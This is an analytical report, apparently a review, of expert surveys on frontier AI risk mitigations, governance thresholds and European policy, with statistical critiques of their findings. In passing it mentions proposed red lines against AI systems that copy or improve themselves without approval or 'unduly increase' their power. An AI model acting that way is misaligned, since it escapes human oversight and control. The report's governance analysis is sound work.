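| Data curation | 51 | 41 | 71 | 66 | 33 |
| Advanced information security | 63 | 49 | 66 | 36 | 41 |
| Safety drills | 64 | 43 | 63 | 34 | 16 |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 61 | 46 | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| Pre-registration of large training runs | 42 | 32 | 46 | 34 | 18 |
| Unlearning techniques | 37 | 16 | 50 | 26 | 9 |

The experts were most optimistic about CBRN risks, where agreement averaged 70% across all 27 measures, followed by critical sectors (65%), bias (57%) and democratic processes (52%). One likely reason is that a CBRN attack or a cyberattack involves particular users and dangerous outputs, which a company can look for and block, while damage to public debate can come from millions of individually harmless messages.

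Incident reporting had the highest agreement for every risk except bias. For critical sectors and CBRN risks, 58% of respondents strongly agreed that it would help, more than for any other measure. For bias, it tied for sixth, and the top measure was advanced access for outside researchers, for example to a model's internal workings or training data. That makes sense if discrimination is a pattern researchers have to look for across many outputs rather than a single event a company can report.

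Support for whistleblower protections varied little between risks, from 66% to 75%. Employees who can safely report concerns are useful whatever the concern is. Support for intolerable risk thresholds ranged from 51% to 78%. Under this measure, a third party, such as a regulator, sets red lines for risk or capabilities, and the company prepares to stop development and deployment as soon as a model crosses one. Half of the respondents strongly agreed that this would reduce CBRN risks. A threshold for intolerable discrimination is harder to define.

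Experts doubted some of the measures companies already used. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all described training their models to avoid harmful behaviour, mostly with human feedback. Only 37% of respondents thought such "harmlessness training" would effectively reduce risks to critical sectors or democratic processes, compared with 46% for CBRN risks and 51% for bias.

The ratings for information security look weak partly because many experts didn't feel able to judge it. Between 21% and 25% answered "I don't know", depending on the risk, and Uuk and colleagues counted those answers in the total. Excluding those answers raises agreement from 63% to 80% for critical sectors and from 66% to 83% for CBRN risks, but agreement for bias remains below half.

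### Capability restrictions across the four risks

A measure's rating can depend heavily on the risk, as it did for capability restrictions. These would limit what a deployed model can do on its own, for instance by preventing it from setting new sub-goals, carrying out long tasks, running other software or browsing the web.

75% of respondents thought limiting models' autonomy and tool use would work against CBRN risks, and 72% thought it would work against risks to critical sectors. For critical sectors, 47% strongly agreed, a share second only to that for incident reporting. An attack on a power grid takes many steps, and a model that can't use tools or work through a long task is much less useful to the attacker. Agreement fell to 49% for risks to democratic processes. Losing tools would hinder someone running thousands of fake accounts, but a chatbot can mislead voters without them.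 Agreement was 33% for bias, since a model can rank job applicants unfairly without any autonomy.

Safety drills, in which a company rehearses its response to an emergency, followed much the same pattern. Some respondents explained that they thought drills would help with sudden crises but found it hard to imagine a realistic drill for slow-developing harms, such as bias or the erosion of democratic debate.

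Data curation means filtering high-risk or poor-quality material out of the training data. Forty-seven per cent strongly agreed that it would reduce bias, the highest share of strong agreement for any measure against that risk. Data curation and capability restrictions have the same average across the four risks, 57%, but they help with quite different risks, so the average alone gives a regulator no basis for choosing between them.

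### Choosing only ten

An expert who thinks nearly everything helps can agree with all 27 measures, but has to leave out 17 when picking ten. If respondents had picked at random, each measure would have appeared on about 37% of the lists, a baseline that agreement shares lack.

Third-party audits were on 64% of the lists. The only other measures that more than half of respondents chose were incident reporting, whistleblower protections and pre-deployment risk assessment. Advanced model access for vetted researchers had the fourth-highest average rating of the 27 measures, but it was on only 39% of the lists, barely more than expected by chance. A more basic form of researcher access fell from sixth place on average ratings to fifteenth among the choices, while prohibiting high-stakes applications rose from 24th to sixth.

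Uuk and colleagues suggested that experts find a prohibition more effective alongside other measures, though they warned that inconsistent answers to a long survey might also explain the shifts. Testing the suggestion would require knowing which measures experts chose together, but the chart shows only how often they chose each one. The wording is another possible explanation. The survey described the prohibition as requiring companies to check who their customers were, so respondents who chose it may have felt that they were getting customer checks as well. Only 29% chose those checks separately.

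Overlap with other measures probably lowered the ranking of the measures on researcher access. Audits, external assessment of a company's testing and both forms of researcher access all let outsiders examine a model or how a company tests it. An expert with only ten choices might pick one or two of these and use the rest for different kinds of measures. A low ranking therefore doesn't mean that experts thought a measure was useless.

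The chart also breaks down the choices by field of expertise. Its percentages correspond to 22 of the 29 AI safety experts choosing third-party audits, compared with 27 of the other 47 experts. The two groups differed most on risk assessments before training begins, which only two of the AI safety experts chose, compared with 24 of the others. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. Several respondents doubted that anyone can forecast a model's capabilities before training. AI safety experts may have been especially aware of this problem, but the published summaries don't show which fields the comments came from.

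In their abstract, the researchers single out incident reporting, audits and pre-deployment assessment because each had more than 60% agreement for all four risks and was on more than 40% of the lists. Whistleblower protections, external assessment of testing, and devoting a significant fraction of staff and computing power to safety also meet both thresholds. The researchers' policy recommendations cover eight priority measures, including whistleblower protections and external assessment but not devoting staff and computing power to safety.

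### How feasible the measures seemed

According to Uuk and colleagues, at least 91% of experts thought each measure was technically feasible. Experts most often answered "not feasible" for customer checks (9.3%), followed by unlearning (8.0%) and sharing safety cases (6.7%), which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Nobody chose that answer for advanced information security.

The 91% is the share of respondents who did not answer "not feasible", so it includes those who answered "I don't know". For unlearning, 25% to 30% answered "I don't know", depending on the risk, and they can hardly be said to believe that unlearning is ready for use.

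The percentages seem to be shares of ratings rather than of people. The 0.7% for whistleblower protections is too small to be a share of people, since one person out of 76 is 1.3%. All the published values are consistent with a total of 300 ratings, or about 75 people rating four risks each. If so, the 9.3% for customer checks represents 28 ratings, which could have come from as few as seven people or as many as 28.

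Few respondents rejected any measure outright, but this does not show that over nine in ten judged it feasible. The option also concerned only scientific and technical maturity, and a measure that engineers know how to implement may still be too expensive or politically impossible.

### The experts' reservations

The written answers were more cautious than the ratings, even for the three leading measures. Several respondents said that the value of pre-deployment risk assessment depends entirely on who does it. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to conclude that it is safe to release. Others pointed out that it is impossible to assess risks that are unforeseen or that change quickly after release.

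Outside auditors avoid some of that conflict of interest, but respondents saw other problems. The field had no standard methods for evaluating models, and auditors needed both expertise and real independence from the companies they audited. Some respondents thought audits would miss bias in a model or harms that develop slowly. Still, 79% agreed that audits would reduce bias. Respondents may have been rating the well-executed audit described in the instructions, while using the comments to raise worries about the audits they expected to see.

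Incident reporting had the fewest critics. Many respondents compared it with aviation, where reports of near misses help prevent later accidents. They wanted prompt reports, clear procedures and some incentive for companies to report. One respondent feared the recipients would receive more information than they could handle.

Only 24 of the 76 experts chose to comment on feasibility, so their views may not represent the rest. Some were sceptical of data curation because filtering is laborious and might make a model less capable. Others thought unlearning was too new to rely on, partly because a model might recover what it had unlearned.

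When asked what else a regulator could require, some respondents proposed fines, liability for damages, and a tax on technology companies to pay for outside safety work. Others wanted a government-run safety organisation, funded by the labs, that could impose safeguards on models above a certain capability. Much of this concerns enforcement, which respondents had been told in the questionnaire to take for granted.

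### Comparison with the 2023 results

Several measures appeared in both surveys in some form. For each of them, fewer people agreed in 2024 that it would reduce any of the four risks than had agreed in 2023 that labs should do it:

| Measure | 2023: labs should do this | 2024: this would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 98% | 70–86% |
| Third-party model audits | 98% | 62–87% |
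| Incident reporting | 96% | 70–91% |
| Bug bounty programmes | 94% | 41–64% |
| Staged deployment | 92% | 51–62% |
| Customer checks | 87% | 39–70% |
| Pre-registration of large training runs | 78% | 32–46% |

The same person could consistently give both answers, so the difference does not show that experts lost faith in these measures over 15 months. For example, someone who doubts that bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) would protect an election could still say that labs should offer them, because they are cheap and probably do no harm.

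Uuk and colleagues warned that their percentages did not show support for adoption, since respondents rated how effective each measure would be without having to weigh its costs or side effects. For example, an expert could agree that banning high-stakes applications would reduce the risk of serious accidents but oppose the ban because it might deprive hospitals of a useful tool.

The respondents and the items changed along with the question. About half of Schuett and colleagues' respondents worked at labs, while the 2024 sample included only a handful of people from industry and many specialists in fields the earlier survey had not covered. The 2024 descriptions were also longer and more demanding. For example, the description of third-party audits gave auditors access to fine-tuning, so they could train the model further to see what it was capable of. Measuring a trend would require asking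 comparable groups the same question at different times, which nobody did here.

The order of the measures is easier to compare than the levels. Risk assessment, audits and incident reporting ranked near the top in both surveys, and pre-registration ranked near the bottom. But the two kinds of judgement can diverge widely. In 2023, 48 of 51 respondents agreed that labs should assess risk before training, while the following year only two of 29 AI safety experts included this measure among their ten.

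## The OECD thresholds survey: 166 experts on when companies should act

Many experts in the two earlier surveys wanted companies to stop work on a model that proved too dangerous, but neither survey covered where the limit should lie. Jonas Schuett of GovAI, the first author of the 2023 survey, studied that question in autumn 2024 with researchers from Oxford and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Their *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems* found agreement among its 166 respondents on what a good threshold would look like, and on examining a model more closely once it passes one. They did not agree on whether to base thresholds on computing power, how to set them, or whether passing one should keep a model off the market.

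### Four kinds of threshold

The researchers defined a threshold as a predefined point above which a developer needs to do more to reduce risk. They asked mainly about four kinds:

- A training compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. The EU threshold of 10^25 operations is one example. A US executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26.
- A capability threshold pairs something a model can do with the safeguards that would be adequate for it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises automated filters, access controls and security measures, among other safeguards.
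- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.
- A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed several, including one against any AI system that can copy or improve itself unless people expressly approve and help.

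The types of threshold that are easiest to measure are the least useful to a regulator for judging harm. A developer can calculate a model's training compute fairly exactly, but a regulator can't infer from that figure what the model can do, let alone what people will do with it. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds address harm directly, but someone has to estimate the probability of that harm.

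Usage of these terms varies. Many people use "capability threshold" for the capability alone and treat the safeguards as a response to it. OpenAI has used "risk thresholds" for what others call capability thresholds. Respondents read the survey's definitions before they began, but some may have answered with their own usage in mind.

### How the survey and the consultation worked

The researchers invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 took part (43.8%) and 116 finished. The paper also reports that 55 started without finishing, which would make 171 participants, so one of the figures must be slightly wrong. The survey ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024, including three deadline extensions, and the results came out in August 2025.

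Respondents rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, on the usual scale from -2 to 2. Some statements contradicted one another. Respondents could skip any statement and add their reasons. About 160 people rated the statements under the first question, on the qualities of a good threshold, but only about 115 rated those on what a company should do after passing a threshold.

A public consultation ran alongside the survey, from 26 July to 1 October. Its 45 participants, at least three of whom also took the survey, answered six open questions. Two analysts then counted how many participants made each point. The counts show which arguments participants raised unprompted, but those who didn't mention an argument may still have agreed with it.

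### Outside checks and conflicts of interest

Of all the statements in the survey, respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has passed a threshold (mean 1.56). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set had the second-highest mean (1.54). Respondents also agreed that companies may play down risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a risk threshold (1.44).

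The experts favored having accredited third parties do the checking (1.28) over government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). A statement that allowed "unaccredited or accredited" auditors scored only 0.46, so accreditation seems to have mattered a good deal.

Respondents firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (-1.43), even temporarily until governments took over (-1.03). They also leaned against leaving the task to governments alone (-0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08), though the statement did not specify how a panel would settle disagreements. A more definite division of labour, in which governments might set outer bounds and companies would choose their own thresholds within them, averaged -0.03.

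The third-highest mean, 1.49, was for the statement that companies should scrutinise a model further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold. Respondents also wanted companies to check models against thresholds before deployment (1.46) and at regular intervals (1.41). They were much less keen on checks before training (0.46), which fits the doubts some respondents to the 2024 mitigations survey had about forecasting a model's capabilities.

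Respondents wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47), enforceable by governments (1.46) and justified by explicit arguments (1.42). They only weakly supported expressing thresholds as numbers or numerical ranges (0.62), and almost a third chose the midpoint, a larger share than for any other statement. This is in tension with the demand for verification, because outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, cites "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons as an example of a phrase that identifies the right danger but is too vague to enforce consistently.

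### The dispute over computing power

The statement that some thresholds should use training compute had a mean of 0.28, compared with 1.13 for capability thresholds, 1.07 for risk thresholds and 1.01 for red lines. The compute statement also had the largest spread of answers in the survey, with a standard deviation of 0.97.

Much of the disagreement was about the purpose of a compute threshold. Respondents agreed that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and that a compute threshold alone should not determine whether a model's risks are unacceptable (1.20). They were more favourable to using one to select models for further scrutiny (0.68). They also thought a company should assess a model's risks further if the model exceeded such a threshold (0.97), although many were not convinced that the threshold should exist.

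Nineteen participants in the consultation said that compute is useful because it tracks capabilities and so lets a regulator identify models early. Twenty-five called it an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 expected any fixed number to go out of date. Twenty-six wanted to combine compute thresholds with other kinds of threshold, three thought compute thresholds were sufficient on their own, and four strongly opposed them.

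Both objections have come up in Europe. Under Article 51 of the *AI Act*, regulators presume that a model above the EU threshold has "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission must amend the threshold when technological change requires it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. A threshold can also miss capable models. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to build one under the limit: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more computation when the model answers questions.

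### How to set thresholds, and how many

Respondents agreed strongly that thresholds need a justification, but no justification for a risk threshold got more than moderate support. Expert opinion scored 0.63, thresholds from other dangerous industries 0.61, and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Basing thresholds on the level of risk people accept in everyday activities such as driving scored -0.02. For capability thresholds, respondents preferred threat models (1.05), which describe how a capability could lead to harm, to experiments on how much a model improves human performance (0.61).

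Thresholds for frontier AI might be adapted from other industries, such as aviation. The US aviation regulator requires that the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, according to OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a meeting at the 2025 AI Action Summit. Some participants at the meeting doubted that anyone could set such a figure for frontier AI, because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have little accident history. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people there began discussing thresholds. Survey respondents gave moderate support to adapting other industries' thresholds, and slightly more (0.82) to the warning that those thresholds might not apply to AI.

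The answers on the number of thresholds are harder to reconcile. Respondents supported a threshold above which risk is unacceptable (mean 1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91). Between the two, they thought companies should keep reducing risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). These answers describe a two-tier system, but the statement that there should be two tiers, "one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risks", had a mean of 0.02.

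Some respondents may have wanted both thresholds plus others, since having more than two tiers scored 0.50. Others seem to have had no firm view, as 23.6% chose the midpoint on the two-tier statement and 9.3% said they didn't know. Respondents rejected a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks (-0.67) and a single compute threshold (-0.53), but wanted separate risk thresholds for different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

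Respondents were also unsure who should be mainly responsible for finding and implementing adequate mitigations. The statement giving AI companies primary responsibility had a mean score of 0.48, although respondents thought companies should have incentives to develop new mitigations (1.20). The researchers described 0.48 as neither agreement nor disagreement, but described a mean of 0.50 on another statement as "somewhat agreed". A difference of 0.02 is too small to justify that distinction, and both results are better read as weak support.

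### Pausing after a red line or a capability threshold

The survey included several pairs of statements that differed mainly in whether they concerned a capability threshold or a red line:

| Response | Capability threshold | Red line |
|---|---|---|
| Pause development and deployment | 0.83* | 1.27 |
| Notify the board of directors | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Notify an independent public body | 1.16 | 1.35 |
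| Notify the government | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Use the threshold to decide whether to pause development | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Use the threshold to decide whether to shut down or roll back a deployed system | 0.71 | 1.07 |

*Only if the company cannot implement adequate mitigations.

Red lines had higher means than capability thresholds throughout, and the gap was wider for pausing and shutting down than for notification. The definitions explain part of this. A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, so a company that finds one in a model has few options except to stop. A company that reaches a capability threshold may still be able to improve its safeguards, so a pause is a last resort.

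It is also easier to agree to pause at a red line that nobody has defined. The survey didn't ask respondents to choose any red lines, and those the scientists proposed in 2024 leave much open to interpretation. For example, one would forbid AI systems from acting to "unduly increase" their power.

Making thresholds less vague can move them further from the danger they are meant to address. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers were divided on red lines for AI systems that do AI research, and even supporters saw difficulties. A red line set at a particular benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but may not match the danger that prompted it. One former researcher at a leading lab called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed limit takes no account of circumstances, which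 also means a company can't argue for an exception.

The rule for capability thresholds also has a loophole. A company must pause only if it can't implement "adequate" mitigations, and respondents agreed that it was still unclear which mitigations would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13). A company that wanted to continue could therefore argue that its safeguards were adequate.

When the survey came out, its researchers could cite commitments of this kind in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company removed its commitment in February 2026, on the grounds that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals.

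### The private sector and everyone else

The researchers compared respondents from the private sector with all the others. They reported these five gaps:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to identify models for further scrutiny | -0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models | -0.42 | 0.52 |
| Notify an independent public body after passing a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
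| Limits of current model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | -0.08 | 0.70 |

"Open models" are those whose weights are widely available. On the statements about open models and compute, the private sector leaned against a proposal that the other groups supported. The compute result matters because picking out models for scrutiny is the most modest use of a compute threshold, and the one European law adopted. Companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, even for models that turned out to be harmless. But people in industry might also oppose the idea because they know how poorly compute predicts what a model can do, and the averages don't show which motive explains the result.

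The comparison between private-sector respondents and the others probably rests on very few people. In the survey's demographic data, 21.6% of respondents worked in the private sector, or about 25 of the 116 who finished. But all five private-sector averages fit a group of exactly 12 people, and all five averages for the others fit a group of 33. For example, -0.167 is -2/12, and 0.788 is 26/33. The researchers may have compared only people who rated every statement, although the paper doesn't say so. With 12 people in a group, one respondent switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would raise the average by a third of a point.

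The researchers listed only gaps whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. If they tested all 98 statements, about five would pass by chance on average, even if the sectors held identical views. The largest gaps found this way also tend to be larger than the real differences. The printed interval for the compute gap, -0.148 to -0.43, doesn't contain the gap itself, which is -0.955. The first number is probably a misprint for -1.48, which would put the gap at the interval's midpoint.

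Still, the split on notifying a public body resembles one in the 2023 survey, where lab staff were less supportive than academics and civil society of telling governments about models in advance. That comparison also involved small groups. Together, the surveys make it plausible that people in industry are warier of outside authorities, but neither reliably measures the difference.

### From a principle to a decision rule

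Nearly everyone can support the principle "act when a model becomes dangerous". To apply it, somebody has to decide what "act" and "dangerous" mean, and the means fall as the statements settle more of this:

1. If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment (1.49). The company loses some time, but the examination may show that the alarm was false.
2. There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25). Respondents could agree without having the same level of risk in mind.
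3. Risk thresholds should inform the decision about whether to deploy a model (1.22). A company could take the threshold into account and deploy the model anyway.
4. If a model passes a capability threshold and the company can't implement adequate mitigations, it should pause (0.83). Here the company may have to give up revenue or let a competitor get ahead.
5. Cost-benefit analysis, or something similar, should determine where a risk threshold lies (0.59). Somebody now has to decide how much possible harm a given benefit is worth.
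6. A model that exceeds a risk threshold may not be deployed. On whether to have a strict rule of this kind, the mean was 0.00.

The last result is easy to misread because the statement was worded negatively. Respondents rated the claim that, "due to the unreliability of current risk estimation methods", exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule, so agreeing meant opposing the rule. Respondents who opposed it for a different reason, such as the cost to industry, had no obvious way to answer.

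Respondents were divided on this statement, and their opposing answers cancelled out to a mean of zero. The statement is not on the paper's list of the five with the most neutral answers, where the lowest figure is 21.7%, or its list of the five with the most "I don't know" answers, where the lowest is 8.7%. At least about 70% of those who rated it must therefore have taken a side.

The six statements concern different kinds of threshold, and between about 115 and 140 people rated each one, so they aren't a controlled comparison. Support didn't fall merely because a statement was binding. The mean was 1.46 for letting governments enforce the actions that companies should take after passing a threshold, and 1.27 for pausing at a red line. Both would bind companies, but the first doesn't specify the actions and the second doesn't specify where the line is. Respondents agreed much less when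 a statement was binding and also specified how companies should reach the decision.

Doubts about measurement may explain this better than reluctance to stop dangerous models. Respondents agreed that the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk thresholds hard to set and apply (1.23). For example, a rule might forbid any model that raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point. If the company estimates an increase of 0.3 points and an outside auditor estimates 3, the rule doesn't specify which estimate to use. Someone could therefore strongly support keeping dangerous models off the market without wanting that decision to depend on such estimates.

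If measurement is the main obstacle, better estimates should increase support for strict rules, but progress on those estimates has been uneven. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out a method for deriving common capability thresholds from expected harm. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, though the numbers are very uncertain. For biological weapons, the method still lacks a key input, which is expert estimates of how much a model would help at each stage of an attack.

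A company may have to act before it knows whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that an upcoming model might meet the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capabilities. Citing this evidence and a recent security incident, OpenAI temporarily slowed the scaling of its models while it strengthened its safeguards.

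### Whether thresholds are the right tool

The researchers acknowledged that they never explicitly asked whether thresholds are appropriate, or for which problems. They warned that the survey may therefore have implied that thresholds are desirable, and that its questions about compute and capabilities may have suggested that thresholds should focus on properties of the model. A few respondents thought the questionnaire was based on the assumption that more capable models are more dangerous, and four found the fixed answers too restrictive for people who rejected its assumptions. The high means for verifiable and enforceable thresholds may partly reflect answers from people who would prefer no thresholds but would want any that existed to be both.

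The doubts came up again when the team presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group on 14 November 2024. According to the OECD (2025), participants wanted more thought about whether and when thresholds are appropriate. Some also distinguished how much risk society should tolerate, which is a value judgement, from how much risk a model poses, which researchers can investigate. Experts who agree on a model's risk might still disagree about whether to release it.

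Participants compared thresholds with speed limits, which make sense if danger rises substantially above a certain speed. If the danger from AI models rises gradually instead, a model just below a threshold will be almost as dangerous as one just above it. Extra scrutiny for only the model above the threshold would still be easy to defend, but banning only that model would be much harder to justify.

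## The European policy Delphi: a study designed to find disagreement

Twenty-nine experts answered the European policy Delphi in spring 2024, and the results came out in December 2025. The study left more room for objections than the OECD thresholds survey, which used fixed answers. Respondents rated separately how desirable and how probable various developments were, and they could explain every answer. Most wanted strong international governance of AI, but far fewer expected it. They also agreed with one another more than the researchers had anticipated, particularly on the need for well-resourced enforcement of the EU's AI Act.

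### Why the researchers looked for disagreement

Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969. Earlier Delphi studies had mostly sought consensus on technical questions. Linstone and Turoff write in *General Applications* that a policy issue has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". A specialist can estimate what a rule would cost or prevent, but whether to adopt it also depends on whose interests count. The panel's job is therefore to set out the options and the evidence for each, and to leave the decision to somebody else.

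European AI law suited this approach because in spring 2024 the AI Act was about to come into force, and nobody knew how strictly regulators would apply it or how well it would fit later models. The researchers, from the EU-funded KT4D project on AI and democracy, wanted to identify the main tensions in European AI governance and learn whether the method could help governments prepare for fast-changing technologies. They drew on guidance in *Advancing the State of Policy Delphi Practice* (de Loë, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2016), a systematic review of how researchers had used the method.

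### Two rounds with different questions

The first questionnaire was open from 16 April to 7 May 2024 and had 22 respondents. They rated eight statements about the future from 1 to 5 for both probability and desirability, ranked risks and priorities, and described how the EU should fill the gaps in its approach. The second questionnaire was open from 28 May to 18 June and had 19 respondents. Its questions were mostly about what the EU should do and which measures mattered most. Only 12 people took part in both rounds.

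The second questionnaire returned to several themes from the first but repeated none of its questions, which is unusual. In *The art in policy Delphi practice*, Vicente Oliva (2026) reviewed 164 policy Delphi studies and found no universally accepted framework, but says participants should at least review the group's answers in a second round. The European researchers did not send the first-round results back in full. Linstone and Turoff also recommend letting people vote again after reading the arguments. In their experience, respondents with strong views often assume that their opponents have misunderstood the problem, and take the other side seriously only in the third round.

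The researchers reported medians, means and measures of spread to describe disagreement. They also labelled the consensus on each item by the combined share of the two most popular neighbouring answers, and in practice 80% or more counted as high. One of the two answers could be the midpoint, which makes some labels misleading. For example, the study reports high consensus that severe restrictions on larger AI models were "neutral to unlikely", but nine of the 18 people counted in that consensus had chosen neutral.

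Linstone and Turoff leave the neutral option out of their scales because it gives little information about a policy dispute. In the European study, the researchers published a full breakdown for five developments. Neutral was the most common probability rating, or tied for most common, for four of them. Some respondents who chose it may have thought the chances were about even, while others may have had no idea.

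### The gap between what experts wanted and what they expected

These are the average ratings for the eight statements:

| Development | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for EU citizens to take part in AI governance | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| Public infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of EU success in AI | 3.95 | 3.09 |
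| A powerful, well-resourced European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proving future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Severe restrictions on larger and more capable models for safety reasons | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| EU regulation hindering innovation and driving companies abroad | 1.86 | 2.64 |
| AI developing too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

Of 21 respondents, 18 considered global governance desirable, but only six of 22 thought it likely. The gap was similar for citizen participation, although the European Commission had been running panels of randomly selected citizens on other subjects since 2022. The researchers called this the "desirability-probability gap". They suggested, but did not test, that talk of an AI race contributes to it because the policies experts want may look like ways of losing the race.

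The study's conclusion that experts saw the most desirable policies as the least probable is too strong. The probability ratings for the six developments that experts favoured are all fairly close to the midpoint, so "uncertain" describes them better than "improbable". Of the six, experts rated severe restrictions on models both least probable and least desirable. The size of the gap between a development's desirability and probability ratings also means little, because a 4 measures something different on each scale.

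The study also treats improbable policies as less feasible, which does not follow. Linstone and Turoff recommend rating policies on both desirability and feasibility. Feasibility depends on the obstacles to carrying out a policy, while probability also depends on whether governments will choose to act. An expert might think the EU could easily set up a citizens' panel on AI and still doubt that it would.

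### Where the experts disagreed

Respondents rated the overall risks of AI similarly, averaging 3.95 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (extreme), with a standard deviation of 0.65. In their comments, however, some worried about harm to society in the near or medium term, and others about threats to human survival in the longer term. When asked to name up to three of the most prominent risks, 12 of 22 chose the concentration of power in AI companies, and five chose the safety and security of advanced systems.

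The same division appeared when the researchers asked in the second round whether international cooperation should focus primarily on the safety of frontier AI. The mean was 2.68 on a scale from strongly disagree (1) to strongly agree (5), and at least ten of the 19 respondents disagreed. One critic argued that safety alone was too narrow a concern and that policy should address concentrations of power. A policymaker partly agreed, but pointed out that talk of safety can bring countries together. Opinions were also mixed on severe restrictions on larger models, which ten of 21 respondents found desirable and five found undesirable, while six were neutral.

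Respondents agreed less about global governance when asked about specific institutions. Of five forums, they rated cooperation on technical standards the most important, but its average was only 3.63 out of 5. International agreements and treaties scored 3.58, with no consensus. Broad cooperation through the United Nations came last, at 2.79, although the first-round statement had given the UN as an example of how global governance might come about. The two rounds had partly different respondents, which may explain some of the change.

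Eighteen of 22 respondents expected governments to fall behind the pace of AI development, but they drew different lessons. One observed that the AI Act took years to draft and that many people still thought it premature. But waiting might let an unsafe product become so widespread that regulators could no longer do much about it. Another respondent rejected the idea that law must chase technology, arguing that regulation sets the values new technology has to conform to.

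### Where the experts agreed

On the AI Act, respondents agreed most clearly about enforcement. Fifteen of 18 considered sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities important for keeping the rules flexible and up to date, and 12 of them chose "very important". Fourteen said the same of amending the rules as technology changes. Ojanen, Björk and colleagues (2026) later drew on these findings, along with workshops and published research, in *Framework for Democratic AI Governance*, a set of recommendations to EU policymakers. They called for more resources for the AI Office, including enough in-house expertise to test models without depending on industry. They also proposed a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, but scheduled it for 2029–32.

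Most respondents (80%) disagreed with continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, while 10% agreed. One argued that competition makes self-regulation unworkable and cited the UK, where developers had promised early access to their models for testing but had not provided it. However, the statement defined self-regulation as standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice, and some experts may have objected to only one of these, a problem with compound statements that Linstone and Turoff warn about. Respondents saw some value in writing standards with industry, rating its importance at 3.56 on average.

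To limit the power of large AI companies, respondents favoured public digital infrastructure (mean 4.42) and stricter antitrust enforcement (4.32). Their answers varied less on public infrastructure than on any other item in the second round. Building up large European AI companies scored only 2.79. One respondent did not see why such companies would serve citizens better, since they would face the same competitive pressures as American ones.

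The panel's rankings give only weak evidence of agreement on transparency and risk mitigation. The researchers listed transparency, fairness and trustworthiness as the panel's top priority, ahead of evaluating and restricting advanced models, regulating access to computing power and data, antitrust and open-source policies, and citizen participation. But respondents had to rank these five priorities, and the average ranks ran only from 2.81 to 3.14, close to the 3 expected from random ranking.

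Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was about 0.006. At least a quarter of the respondents ranked transparency first, and at least a quarter ranked it last. Evaluations and restrictions each had an average rank of exactly 3, and most respondents placed them in the middle. The experts may well have supported all five measures, as respondents in the other surveys did, but they did not agree on which should come first. The researchers acknowledged that respondents found the ranking questions difficult, and discarded another question because some people had ranked its options while others had rated them.

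### The AI Act's risk-based approach through both rounds

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and sets stricter rules for the riskier ones. One first-round statement predicted that this approach would prove "future-proof and appropriate" as general-purpose systems became more capable. In the second round, the researchers asked how important the approach was for keeping the regulation future-proof, alongside five other factors. The published percentages and means imply these counts, where 1 is the lowest rating for probability, desirability or importance and 5 the highest:

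| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: probability that the approach proves future-proof | 2 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3.10 |
| Round 1: desirability | 2 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3.70 |
| Round 2: importance of the risk-based approach | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3.61 |
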